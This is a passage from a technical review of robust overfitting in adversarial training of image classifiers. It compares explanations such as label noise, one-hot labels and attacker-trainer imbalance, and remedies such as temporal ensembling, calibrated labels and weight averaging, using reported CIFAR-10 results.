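The penalty makes the model slightly worse on unmodified inputs and slightly better under attack. The regression model was trained without attacks, but Donhauser and colleagues found the same benefit in adversarially trained logistic regression. They used 1,000 examples with 8,000 features each, only one of which determined the class. An attack that could change each feature by up to 0.1 pushed about 8% of the examples across the true class boundary, which made their labels wrong. When the attack could not change the feature that determined the class, all labels stayed correct. Fully fitting the data reduced robustness in both cases, and the robust test errors were similar.

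Donhauser and colleagues suggest that this happens because training continues after every example is on the right side of the boundary. The continued training moves the boundary further from the closest examples by spreading small weights over irrelevant inputs. Suppose the deciding input has a weight of 1 and each of 8,000 irrelevant inputs has a weight of 0.001. The irrelevant weights cause errors on only about 3% of unmodified examples. But an attacker who shifts every irrelevant input by 0.1 changes the score by 0.8, which is enough to reverse the prediction for more than half of all examples.

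Robust overfitting can therefore occur without label noise, at least in linear models. This is evidence against the theory of Chengyu Dong and colleagues as a general explanation. It is weaker evidence against the one-hot hypothesis of Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, because the logistic model also loses robustness while training pushes its confidence towards 1. However, full confidence is correct for the labels in the noiseless version, so a mismatch between label and image can't explain why the extra training is harmful. The one-hot hypothesis also doesn't apply to the regression model, which has no one-hot labels.

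Fully fitting the linear logistic model also increased its error on unmodified examples, whereas the natural accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks usually rises during robust overfitting. After removing doubtful images from a set of handwritten 1s and 3s, Donhauser and colleagues still found that early stopping made small neural networks more robust. A stricter test would use computer-generated pictures whose true class is known after every permitted change. If label noise is the cause, a deep network should not overfit on them.

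Noise in the training targets can still increase error under attack. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved that every method that fits noisy training targets closely has an extra error under attack, which depends on the largest noise value within the attacker's reach. In one simulation with 80 training points, a smooth curve had an error of 0.072 without an attack and 0.158 with one. Changing the curve only at the training points, so that it passed within 0.3 of each noisy target, left the error without an attack at 0.072 but raised the error under attack to 0.489.

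The extra term is zero when there is no noise. This is compatible with the linear result because Peng and Yang consider the best possible way to fit the data, while Donhauser and colleagues consider the solution that gradient descent finds. Without noise, a robust exact fit may exist that training doesn't reach. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) similarly shows that fitting the training set is not harmful in itself. It proves that, for well-separated classes and under some further conditions, infinitely many large networks fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and are also robust on new data.

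### An imbalance between attack and training

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a trainer. Before the learning rate drops, the trainer can't fit all the attacked images, and robust accuracy stays roughly level. The smaller steps after the drop let the network draw finer boundaries around individual training images, and the attack used in training becomes too weak to counter them.

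Their explanation of the damage relies on non-robust features, which are faint patterns that help to identify a class but that an attacker can change. It works as follows:

1. Before the drop, an attack adds a faint dog pattern to a training picture of a cat, and the network calls the picture a dog.
2. After the drop, the network fits the picture's label, so it learns to connect this dog pattern with "cat".
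3. An attacker can now take a new picture of a dog and strengthen its own dog pattern until the network calls it a cat.

The new attack is easier than the old one, which needed to add a pattern from another class. This gives the one-hot hypothesis a missing mechanism by which fitting one image can make the network fail on others.

Several experiments support this sequence. Wang and colleagues saved attacked training images that a network had misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later versions of the network on them. The network classified most of them correctly when the learning rate was dropped, but less than 25% without the drop, even after epoch 150. Attacked test images also contained less and less of the pattern of the class that the network mistook them for, as the third step predicts.

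The direction of the errors is stronger evidence. If the network often mistook training cats for dogs before the learning-rate drop, it should more often mistake test dogs for cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes. It grew after the drop but stayed close to zero when there was no drop. Overconfidence alone doesn't predict which classes the network will confuse. The label-shuffling experiment of Hongsin Lee and Chung could test this more sharply, because the new errors should follow the shuffled labels of the hard images.

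Learning-rate experiments give the theory weaker support. In the PGD-AT runs of Wang and colleagues, robust overfitting appeared whenever they lowered the rate, became worse with larger drops and did not appear without one. But Chengyu Dong and colleagues observed it at a constant rate, and on SVHN it began before the first drop. The theory can account for these results if the trainer was already too strong in those runs, but without an independent measure of the trainer's strength, the only evidence of an imbalance is the overfitting itself.

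If label noise causes robust overfitting, a larger perturbation budget should increase it by making the original labels less accurate. The game account instead predicts that a stronger attacker will restore the balance and reduce overfitting. After the learning-rate drop, Wang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to as much as 16/255, and robust overfitting decreased. This favours the game account, but not decisively, because a stronger attack also makes the training images harder to fit, and unsuitable labels can do little harm if the network doesn't fit them.

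Results from runs that keep one budget throughout are less consistent. Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting was worst at a budget of about 10/255 and declined at larger ones, while *NoiLIn* reports that it kept getting worse up to 16/255.

### An attacker with the wrong goal

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, attribute robust overfitting to the loss that the attack maximizes. An attacker wants the network to choose a wrong class, but PGD looks for the image with the highest cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, so lowering it in training limits the error, but raising it in an attack doesn't guarantee a misclassification.

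Suppose there are ten classes and two permitted versions of a picture. On version A, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each. On version B, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one other class 0.51. The network classifies A correctly, with a cross-entropy of 2.21, and misclassifies B, with a cross-entropy of 0.71. Because PGD searches for the version with the higher cross-entropy, it selects A and misses the adversarial example, B.

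The alternative attack, BETA, maximizes the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class. It does this separately for each wrong class and keeps the most damaging result. The network then trains on that image with ordinary cross-entropy and the original label. Attacker and trainer now optimize different quantities, which is why the game is no longer zero-sum. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent, include accuracy against APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

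| Training method | PGD, 40 steps, best | PGD, 40 steps, final | APGD, best | APGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES | 47.76 | 42.92 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

Robust overfitting almost disappears with BETA, although the training labels are unchanged. This is the most direct challenge to the one-hot hypothesis, because one-hot labels should still push the network to be certain about hard images.

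The size of the effect is uncertain, however. PGD-AT's accuracy fell 6.5 points from its peak against PGD but only 1.7 points against APGD, so there was little overfitting to remove as measured by APGD. The final PGD-AT network also did better against APGD than against PGD, which is strange because APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack.

The proposed cause, a mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error, appears unnecessary for robust overfitting. With two classes, cross-entropy rises whenever the wrong class's score rises relative to the correct one, so PGD and BETA have equivalent objectives. Yet Donhauser and colleagues found robust overfitting in two-class logistic regression, where the worst attack can be calculated exactly. The mismatch may still contribute when there are ten classes.

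A defender of the one-hot hypothesis could also reply that BETA changes which images the network trains on, and perhaps how closely it fits them. Measuring the network's confidence on the hardest training images at the end of training would test this reply. If BETA leaves that confidence low, its success is compatible with the one-hot hypothesis. If the confidence is close to 1 and robustness on new images still doesn't fall, fitting one-hot labels can't be enough to cause robust overfitting.

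### Features that classes share

Wei and colleagues propose that networks learn features shared by several classes early in adversarial training and later drop them. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, so wheels help a network rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes but not distinguish a car from a truck. When a one-hot label sets the target probability for "car" to 1, any feature that also raises the score for "truck" makes that target harder to reach. The network can lower its training loss further by relying on features that only cars have, even though it then has fewer other features to use when an attacker disturbs those.

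To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each of the network's internal features contributed to the score of each class on attacked test images. They then compared these contributions for every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. A higher total means the classes share more features. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the total was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the final checkpoint. It changed little between the best and final checkpoints when the budget was 2/255, or when the network learned from the softer predictions of a teacher network.

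This is good evidence that the network's features change during robust overfitting, but it doesn't show that the change causes the loss of robustness. The final network shared far fewer features than the network at epoch 10, yet it withstood the attack on more test images (42.5% versus 36.9%). The amount of sharing therefore isn't a reliable guide to robustness. Memorizing individual images could also reduce the sharing as a side effect.

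A simplified model provides part of the missing link. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one that it shares with each of the other two. The classifier gives a weight w₁ to the features that belong to one class and w₂ to the shared ones. Wei and colleagues prove that:

- above a certain perturbation budget, adversarial training sets w₂ to zero but keeps w₁ positive;
- increasing w₂ up to w₁ always makes the classifier more robust;
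- softer labels raise the budget at which w₂ becomes zero.

The theorems compare the end results of training at different budgets. They don't show that a network first learns the shared features and then drops them, which is the central claim about robust overfitting.

Robust overfitting with two classes is also hard to explain on this account. A feature that both classes share is useless for telling them apart, so dropping it can't reduce robustness. The two-class results of Donhauser and colleagues must therefore have another cause. Training image networks on only two CIFAR-10 classes would test the account. It predicts little or no robust overfitting there, while the one-hot hypothesis predicts robust overfitting wherever there are enough hard images.

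### A cheap solution and an expensive one

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ask why adversarially trained networks do well on new clean images but badly on new attacked ones. They answer in terms of how many parameters each kind of classifier needs. Take an ordinary classifier that is accurate but not robust, and add a correction around every training image:

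- within the perturbation budget of training image i, answer with its label yᵢ;
- everywhere else, give the ordinary classifier's answer.

The combined classifier withstands every permitted attack on the training images. New images almost always lie outside the corrected regions, so on them it is as accurate as the ordinary classifier and as easy to attack. For N training images with D values each, the corrections need on the order of N × D extra parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. A classifier that is robust on new images may need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with D, even if the classes are far enough apart for such a classifier to exist.

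All the labels in this argument are correct, so a network could have a large robust generalization gap simply because memorizing the training set is much easier than becoming robust everywhere. Li and Li also prove, for a two-layer network and artificial data, that adversarial training passes through three stages and ends in this kind of memorization.

The construction can't literally describe the CIFAR-10 networks, because N × D is roughly four times the number of weights in a WRN-28-10, which still fits its attacked training images. The exponential requirement applies only to the worst possible data.

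Li and Li use "robust overfitting" for the gap itself. A shortage of parameters can explain why robust test accuracy never gets very high, but the weights at the peak show that the same network can do better than it does at the end of training. Explaining the fall after the peak therefore requires a reason why training leaves the better solution. If the parameter-count argument is right, the gap should persist even with perfectly chosen soft labels, whereas the one-hot hypothesis mainly implies that the fall would disappear.

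### Instability that adds up

Stability theory concerns how much a trained network would change if one training image were replaced. If the change is small, the network can't depend much on any single image, and its training and test performance must be similar. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) applies this idea to robust overfitting. The adversarial gradient can change abruptly, so two nearly identical networks can receive noticeably different updates. These differences can accumulate over many steps, which adds a term to the bound on the gap between training and test performance. This term grows with the number of steps and the perturbation budget.

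*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) removes the extra term by training on a smoothed version of the loss, and reports that this reduces robust overfitting. This result supports a role for instability, but smoothing can also stop a network from fitting hard images closely.

The bounds do little to identify the cause. They limit how large the gap can become without showing that it does become large, and they don't distinguish between hard and easy images. In the bound that Zhang and colleagues derive in *PRBench*, part of the term that grows with training remains when the perturbation budget is zero. Taken at face value, this bound would allow ordinary training to overfit in the same way, though ordinary training rarely does.

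### Wrong labels that help

*NoiLIn* reduces robust overfitting by training with some wrong labels, which looks like evidence against the label account. In every epoch, the method gives wrong labels to a new random set of training images. The set starts at 5% of the images and grows whenever robust accuracy on held-out images declines, up to 60% for PGD-AT.

The benefit comes from the labels used to train the network. When *NoiLIn* used wrong labels only in the attack, robustness fell. Pushing a picture of a cat away from the label "ship" doesn't bring it closer to the boundary of the cat class, so the network trains on a nearly clean picture.

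A defender of the one-hot hypothesis could reply that the wrong labels change from epoch to epoch, so the network has no fixed error to memorize. If 40% of the labels are wrong in each epoch, they average out to a softer label with a target of 0.6 for the correct class, which should help if the hypothesis is correct. Fixed wrong labels do have a different effect, since robust test accuracy was much lower when Hongsin Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of easy images once and kept them fixed.

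But this reply doesn't explain the whole effect. *NoiLIn* also includes tests of label smoothing, which uses the softer target directly, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The accuracies against AutoAttack, in percent, were:

| Labels | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 48.09 | 43.30 |
| Smoothed by a fixed 0.1 | 48.44 | 44.59 |
| Smoothed on the same schedule as the wrong labels | 48.68 | 45.23 |
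| Random wrong labels | 48.74 | 47.93 |

Smoothing on the same schedule reduced the fall from 4.8 points to 3.5, while random wrong labels reduced it to 0.8. Average confidence targets alone can't account for that difference. *NoiLIn* attributes it to the variety of labels the network is trained on over time. Constantly changing labels also make the updates noisier, which could prevent the network from fitting individual images closely.

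Linear experiments support the same conclusion. Donhauser and colleagues flipped a fixed set of training labels. With enough wrong labels, no linear classifier could fit the whole training set under attack, and the trained model was more robust than one that had fitted correct labels perfectly. A suitable weight penalty still worked better. In this setting, the wrong labels helped by preventing an exact fit and did not need to correct overconfident targets.

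### Which accounts compete with the label account?

The cross-class account depends on one-hot labels, because they penalize features shared between classes, while softer labels preserve those features. It describes the same effect as the one-hot hypothesis, but in terms of features rather than confidence. The two could still differ on which images and classes are affected.

Much the same is true of the faint patterns in Wang and colleagues' account. A network that learns to call a dog pattern "cat" has fitted a label that doesn't match part of the attacked image, and Wang and colleagues interpret soft labels as a way to correct such false connections. They separately claim that the balance between attacker and trainer decides when this happens. This claim conflicts with the label-noise account about what a stronger training attack should do, but it agrees with the one-hot hypothesis that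 the harm comes from fitting difficult images late in training.

Stability theory concerns individual updates and is compatible with almost any account of which images matter. Li and Li mostly explain the gap rather than the fall, so their explanation and the one-hot hypothesis could both be right.

The explanations that really compete with the label-based one are the noiseless theory and the non-zero-sum account. Donhauser and colleagues show that robust overfitting can occur in linear models even when the labels are entirely suitable, so unsuitable labels aren't necessary for it there. Robey and colleagues report that it can nearly vanish in deep networks with the one-hot labels unchanged, which would mean that such labels aren't enough to cause it, even at the usual perturbation budget. This second result bears more directly on CIFAR-10, but how strongly it counts against the label-based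 explanation depends on whether the BETA networks really fit the hard images.

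## Remedies and what their success proves

If one-hot labels cause robust overfitting, softer labels should prevent it. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested this with temporal ensembling (TE), and robust accuracy hardly fell after its peak. Later methods that soften the labels in other ways do about as well. But so do some methods that don't change the labels, and early stopping avoids the fall but doesn't show what causes it. A remedy is evidence that one-hot labels cause robust overfitting only if it works because of how it changes the labels.

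### How temporal ensembling works

Laine and Aila introduced temporal ensembling in 2017 for semi-supervised learning, where most training images have no label. The method keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues update it once per epoch:

pᵢ ← η · pᵢ + (1 − η) · f(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the current prediction on clean image i. With η = 0.9, each update keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new prediction, so predictions from the last seven epochs make up about half of the average.

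The training loss is the PGD-AT loss plus a penalty:

max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of { CE(f(x′), yᵢ) + w · ‖f(x′) − p̂ᵢ‖² }

where p̂ᵢ is the running average, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between this average and the prediction on the attacked image. The attack maximizes the whole expression, so it also looks for images that move the prediction away from the average. TRADES can use the same penalty.

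The weight w starts small and rises to 30 along the left half of a Gaussian bell curve. This ramp-up lets the network fit the easy images to their one-hot labels early in training. After the learning rate drops, the penalty keeps the predictions on hard images close to their earlier, less confident values.

Take an example with two classes in which the running average gives the correct class a probability of 0.6. If the network gives that class a probability of p on the attacked image, the loss is

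−log p + 2w(p − 0.6)²

The factor of 2 appears because an error in one class's probability causes an equal error in the other's. The loss is lowest where p(p − 0.6) = 1/(4w). With w = 30, this gives p = 0.61, where the loss is 0.50, compared with 9.6 at p = 1. At the same w, an easy image with a running average of 0.95 can still reach 0.96. Without the penalty, the loss would be lowest at p = 1. This stays true until w reaches about 0.6, so the penalty restrains the network very little at the start of the ramp-up.

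The running average rises from 0.6, however, because each epoch adds a prediction slightly above it, and the higher average allows a higher prediction in the next epoch. If the network reached the minimum in every epoch and was equally confident on clean and attacked images, the average would rise to about 0.72 over 100 epochs. Networks are usually more confident on clean images, which would make the average rise faster. TE therefore slows the growth of confidence without stopping it, and a much longer run might show more overfitting.

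### Temporal ensembling and its competitors

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues compared TE with four other remedies, all added to PGD-AT:

- Label smoothing gives every image the same softened target.
- Self-adaptive training uses a running average of the network's predictions as the label.
- Distillation with weight averaging trains the network on the predictions of other networks and also averages its weights over the course of training.
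- Co-teaching trains two networks at once. Each selects training images for the other and filters out those whose labels look wrong.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, the results in percent were:

| Method | Natural, final | Robust, best | Robust, final | Fall, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT alone | 84.82 | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |
| Label smoothing | 85.16 | 49.02 | 44.39 | 4.63 |
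| Self-adaptive training | 81.86 | 50.21 | 49.73 | 0.48 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 85.26 | 50.42 | 49.83 | 0.59 |
| Co-teaching | 82.22 | 49.60 | 48.49 | 1.11 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.79 | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 |

The TE network is more robust at the end of training than the PGD-AT network is at its peak, so TE achieves more than early stopping. This is probably because the PGD-AT network peaks while the smaller training steps are still improving it but overfitting has already begun. TE slows the overfitting, which gives the smaller steps more time to improve the network.

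TE also worked on SVHN, where it reduced the fall from 8.4 points to 0.8, and with TRADES on CIFAR-10, where it reduced the average fall over three runs from 2.1 points to 0.6. It removed less of the fall in a larger network, WRN-34-10, where robust accuracy against ten-step PGD still fell by 2.7 points, compared with 6.3 for PGD-AT.

TE, self-adaptive training and distillation are about equally robust. The Tsinghua group concluded that TE gives better robustness than the other methods, and against ten-step PGD it did finish first, at 54.8%, with its closest competitor at 53.8%. Against AutoAttack, self-adaptive training and distillation finished slightly ahead of TE, but the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs of TE. Distillation also keeps 2.5 points more natural accuracy.

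Label smoothing removed only about a fifth of the fall in robust accuracy. This makes sense if the problem is excessive confidence on hard images, because label smoothing softens the labels of clear and doubtful images equally. Co-teaching removed most of the fall, even though it keeps the one-hot labels and only leaves out some of the images. This agrees with the finding that hard images do damage, and it shows that softening their labels isn't the only way to prevent that damage.

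### Is it the softer target that helps?

TE penalizes differences between the prediction on an attacked image and past predictions on the clean one, so it may work by making predictions consistent rather than by lowering the target. Shudong Zhang and colleagues argue in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* that consistency is the common mechanism behind many remedies, including TE.

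A simpler penalty added to PGD-AT compares the network's prediction on the attacked image with its current prediction on the clean image. This penalty keeps no record of earlier epochs, but it still greatly reduced a ResNet-18's robust generalization gap. Squared differences worked better than the KL divergence that TRADES uses, but they also reduced natural accuracy the most.

A network that gave the correct class a probability of 1 on both the clean and the attacked image would have no cross-entropy loss and would not incur this penalty. But full confidence is hard to reach on an image near the decision boundary. Suppose the network gives such an image a probability of 0.73 when clean and 0.55 under attack. With a weight of 30, the penalty is about 2.0, and the cross-entropy is 0.6. Halving the network's scores changes the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.52 and cuts the total loss from 2.6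 to 1.2. The network can therefore reduce its loss by becoming less confident, much as it can with TRADES. Because a consistency penalty may also lower confidence on hard images, the two explanations are difficult to separate.

Shudong Zhang and colleagues then took the clean prediction from a more stable source, a "mean teacher" whose weights are a running average of the network's own. At the best checkpoint, accuracy against AutoAttack was 50.75%, compared with 46.96% for PGD-AT and 50.30% in their rerun of TE. When they removed the weight averaging but kept the penalty, the generalization gap hardly changed. The penalty therefore accounted for most of the reduction in overfitting, while the averaging mainly raised robust accuracy slightly.

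In their experiments, introducing the penalty at epoch 100, when the learning rate first drops, gave higher robust accuracy (50.75% against 49.63%) and 4 points more natural accuracy than introducing it at epoch 1. A remedy that acts only late in training is therefore enough, as one would expect if the damage comes from late fitting.

### Matching the labels to measured accuracy

Chengyu Dong and colleagues tested the label account more directly, using calibrated labels. They varied how soft the labels were and checked whether the best labels matched how often predictions were right. Confidence is calibrated when, for example, the network is right on 60% of the images it classifies with a probability of 0.6.

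Their method first trains a network with PGD-AT and then uses its predictions to build labels for a second network with the same architecture. It divides the first network's class scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities, so that a T above 1 makes the predictions less confident. It then mixes the result with the one-hot label:

new label = λ · f(x′; T) + (1 − λ) · one-hot label

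Chengyu Dong and colleagues choose T and λ to minimize cross-entropy on attacked images held out from training. Cross-entropy is a good criterion for this because, on average, it is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. (For λ, the formula as printed can't be the whole procedure. Mixing in an image's own label always lowers the cross-entropy, so the formula would always choose the one-hot label.)

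Two theorems state that some temperature and some mixing ratio bring the label at least as close to the true distribution as the unchanged prediction. "At least as close" allows the two distances to be equal, so T = 1 and λ = 1, which change nothing, already satisfy the theorems. The support for the method comes from its results. For a pre-activation ResNet-18, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, was:

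| Data | Labels | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot | 47.35 | 41.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | T = 2, λ = 0.5 | 48.76 | 46.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibrated: T = 1.47, λ = 0.8 | 49.05 | 48.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot | 24.79 | 19.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | T = 2, λ = 0.5 | 25.77 | 23.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | Calibrated: T = 1.53, λ = 0.83 | 26.36 | 26.24 |

The fixed values of 2 and 0.5 come from earlier work on distillation. They also give soft labels, but they leave a fall of about 2 points that calibration almost eliminates. A calculation with two classes suggests why. It gives the following targets for the correct class on CIFAR-10:

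| First network's probability | Target with T = 2, λ = 0.5 | Target with calibrated values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Calibration barely changes the target for an easy image but makes it much lower for a hard one. The two methods therefore differ mostly on hard images, and the one with calibration overfits less.

When Chengyu Dong and colleagues varied T and λ separately, the values that gave the best fit on held-out images also gave the highest robust test accuracy. If softer labels helped in general, labels softer than the best fit would have helped too, so the result supports the claim that ordinary labels are too confident. It doesn't show that ordinary labels misdescribe the images, because the calibrated labels reflect how often a particular kind of network is right under attack.

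### Softer labels for harder images

Difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), by Hyungyu Lee and colleagues, softens each label according to how often the network gets the image wrong. The procedure counts errors on the clean images until epoch 90 and rescales the counts so that the easiest image has a difficulty s of 0 and the hardest has 1. From then on, the target for the correct class is

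1 − (1 − λ) · s

and the other classes share the rest equally. If λ is 0.5, for example, the easiest image keeps a target of 1, an image with a difficulty of 0.4 gets 0.8, and the hardest gets 0.5.

Theorem 9 supports softening the targets of harder images more, but the method's formula is a separate choice. The theorem assumes a linear model in which images differ in the strength of their robust feature. To get the most robust classifier, each image's target should be proportional to that strength. Applied literally, this rule would give an image with no robust feature a target of 0, which is below the target for random guessing.

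The most useful comparison is between DPLS and ordinary label smoothing with the same average target. Both methods soften the labels by the same total amount and differ only in how they distribute it. With PGD-AT and a WRN-28-10, robust accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack, in percent, was:

| Data | PGD-AT | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80 | 52.56 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
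| CIFAR-100 | 27.36 | 28.05 | 27.67 | 29.33 |
| SVHN | 35.20 | 40.87 | 38.44 | 42.01 |
| STL-10 | 33.12 | 33.15 | 32.05 | 34.75 |

On CIFAR-10, uniform smoothing added 0.2 points and DPLS added 2.2. Softer targets evidently do much more good on hard images than on easy ones. DPLS also did better than removing the hardest images, so these images are useful when training doesn't demand certainty about them. (On SVHN, accuracy against PGD rose by almost 24 points, from 52.9% to 76.5%, but the stronger attack shows a gain of less than 7. Much of the apparent gain against PGD was therefore not real robustness.)

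DPLS probably does more than prevent robust overfitting. It raised CIFAR-10 robust accuracy from 83.0% to 84.5% at a perturbation budget of 2/255, where robust overfitting is weak or absent and removing hard images slightly hurts performance.

Hyungyu Lee and colleagues also compared DPLS with TE and two other remedies in 200-epoch runs with the same WRN-28-10. Against Adaptive Auto Attack, DPLS reached 53.98% accuracy, distillation with weight averaging 53.49%, self-adaptive training 52.94% and TE 52.84%. Against ordinary PGD, TE was slightly ahead of DPLS, at 58.31% to 58.14%. They don't report how far accuracy fell from its peak in each run, so the comparison shows which method gives the most robust network but not which removes the most overfitting. Adding weight averaging to DPLS raised robust accuracy to 55.91%, a gain of almost 2 points that doesn't come from changing the labels.

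### Why a more robust teacher can be worse

In adversarial distillation, a student network learns from the predictions of a robust teacher network instead of one-hot labels. Hongsin Lee and Chung found that the most robust teacher often doesn't produce the most robust student, because the student's robustness depends on how confident the teacher is about images that the student can't learn robustly.

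They averaged the results of five distillation methods for each of two teachers. The confident teacher is a WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2021 with 100 million generated images. The uncertain teacher is a smaller WRN-34-20 by Chen and Lee. Entropy measures a prediction's uncertainty and ranges here from 0 for complete certainty to 2.30 for ten equally likely classes. The accuracies are in percent:

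| Teacher | Entropy on unlearnable images | Student's natural accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Fall from peak, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.059 | 84.33 | 40.68 | 7.23 |
| Uncertain | 1.882 | 85.10 | 50.59 | 0.53 |

An entropy of 0.059 corresponds to a probability of about 0.993 for one class, while an entropy of 1.882 corresponds to about 0.46 for one class and 0.06 for each of the others. The confident teacher's predictions on these images are therefore almost one-hot, and its students do about as badly as a network trained with PGD-AT.

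Theorem 4.8 explains the difference in the simplified model described earlier, where the student can see the useful feature u but not the feature v of the unlearnable examples. If z is the student's score for the correct class and q is the teacher's probability for that class, the distillation loss is

q · log(1 + exp(−z)) + (1 − q) · log(1 + exp(z))

Its slope with respect to z is the student's probability minus q. Both teachers are confident about the learnable examples, but they differ on the unlearnable ones. The uncertain teacher gives q = 1/2 for these. A student that can't detect v starts with a score close to zero, so its probability is already close to 1/2 and it has almost nothing to learn from them. The confident teacher gives q close to 1, so the slope stays well below zero until the student raises its score, which it can do only by using the noise in each example.

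By the theorem, the student learns u from either teacher with high probability. With the uncertain teacher, the student's responses to the noise stay as small as they were at the start, and its robust test error tends to zero. This holds for longer than ordinary adversarial training takes to memorize noise. With the confident teacher, the student memorizes the noise of at least one unlearnable example, and its robust test error is at least about one half. The theorem's main weakness, shared with the same model's theorem on ordinary adversarial training, is that the training attack can't change the noise that the student memorizes.

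The two teachers also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of uncertainty. Hongsin Lee and Chung kept the architecture and training data the same by using a network as its own teacher. The student overfitted less when they took the teacher from the peak of robust accuracy, and more when they took it from the end of the same run, after it had overfitted.

They also tested a larger collection of public networks as teachers. The student's robust accuracy correlated negatively with the teacher's robust accuracy, but strongly and positively with the teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images. Choosing a teacher this way requires only training one PGD-AT network, collecting the training images it gets wrong at its peak, and measuring each candidate's entropy on them under attack. However, teachers with high entropy on hard images may have high entropy in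 general, so the correlation alone doesn't show that only the hard images matter.

### Remedies that leave the labels alone

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the weights instead of the labels. Before each update, it finds a small change to the weights that raises the adversarial loss. It then computes the gradient with the changed weights and applies the update to the original ones, so training favours flat solutions.

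A simpler method averages the weights over many training steps. *Robust Alignment* (Yanyun Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each step keeps 99.9% of the old average and adds 0.1% of the current weights. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 steps with the usual batches of 128 images, so after ten epochs only 2% of the old average remains. The method therefore smooths out the changes of the last few epochs and can't work by preserving the network from before the overfitting.

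*Robust Alignment* collects results for a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from earlier papers and its own reruns. These are the accuracies at the best checkpoint, in percent:

| Method | Softens labels? | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | No | 83.50 | 49.89 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | No | 81.11 | 50.09 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | Yes | 84.06 | 49.82 |
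| Temporal ensembling | Yes | 82.04 | 50.12 |

At their peak, all four networks are within 0.3 points of each other under AutoAttack, so softening the labels has no advantage there over changing how the weights develop. The table doesn't show how far each network's robust accuracy fell afterwards.

The two kinds of remedy can be combined. Hyungyu Lee and colleagues found that adding DPLS raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.1 points for TRADES and by 0.6 points, from 55.5% to 56.1%, for adversarial weight perturbation. The smaller gain may mean that DPLS and weight perturbation partly prevent the same damage, though a network that is already more robust is usually harder to improve.

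Data augmentation also leaves most labels unchanged. Rice and colleagues found that cutout added almost no benefit over early stopping alone. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that augmentation helps considerably more when combined with weight averaging.

### Generated images and current scores

The largest gains in robust accuracy have come from more data. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into new images, can supply millions of extra training images that resemble CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues used such images in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), and Wang, Pang and colleagues used images from better generators in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

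RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust networks with AutoAttack. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists three RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, all for a WRN-70-16: 66.1% for Gowal and colleagues, 70.7% for Wang, Pang and colleagues, and 71.1% for Peng and colleagues (2023). The network in the 2024 study of scaling laws and human alignment reaches 73.7%. TE's final score of 49.6% with a ResNet-18 is 24 points below that, and the calibrated labels' score of 48.8% is 25 points below.

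Most of that difference is weak evidence about the remedies, because the leading networks are much larger and had far more training data. A fairer comparison is with a pre-activation ResNet-18, similar in size to the TE network, that Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 million generated images. It scores 58.5% on RobustBench, about 9 points above TE, and its natural accuracy is also higher, at 87.4%. Without extra data, progress at this size has been slow. The best network in *Robust Alignment* reaches 51.7%, only 1.5 points more than TE in that paper's comparison.

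### Does the label account survive the success of extra data?

When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 pictures to CIFAR-10, ten times the size of its training set, robust accuracy largely stopped falling, even though some of the new labels were probably wrong. If unsuitable labels were enough to cause robust overfitting, adding these pictures shouldn't have helped.

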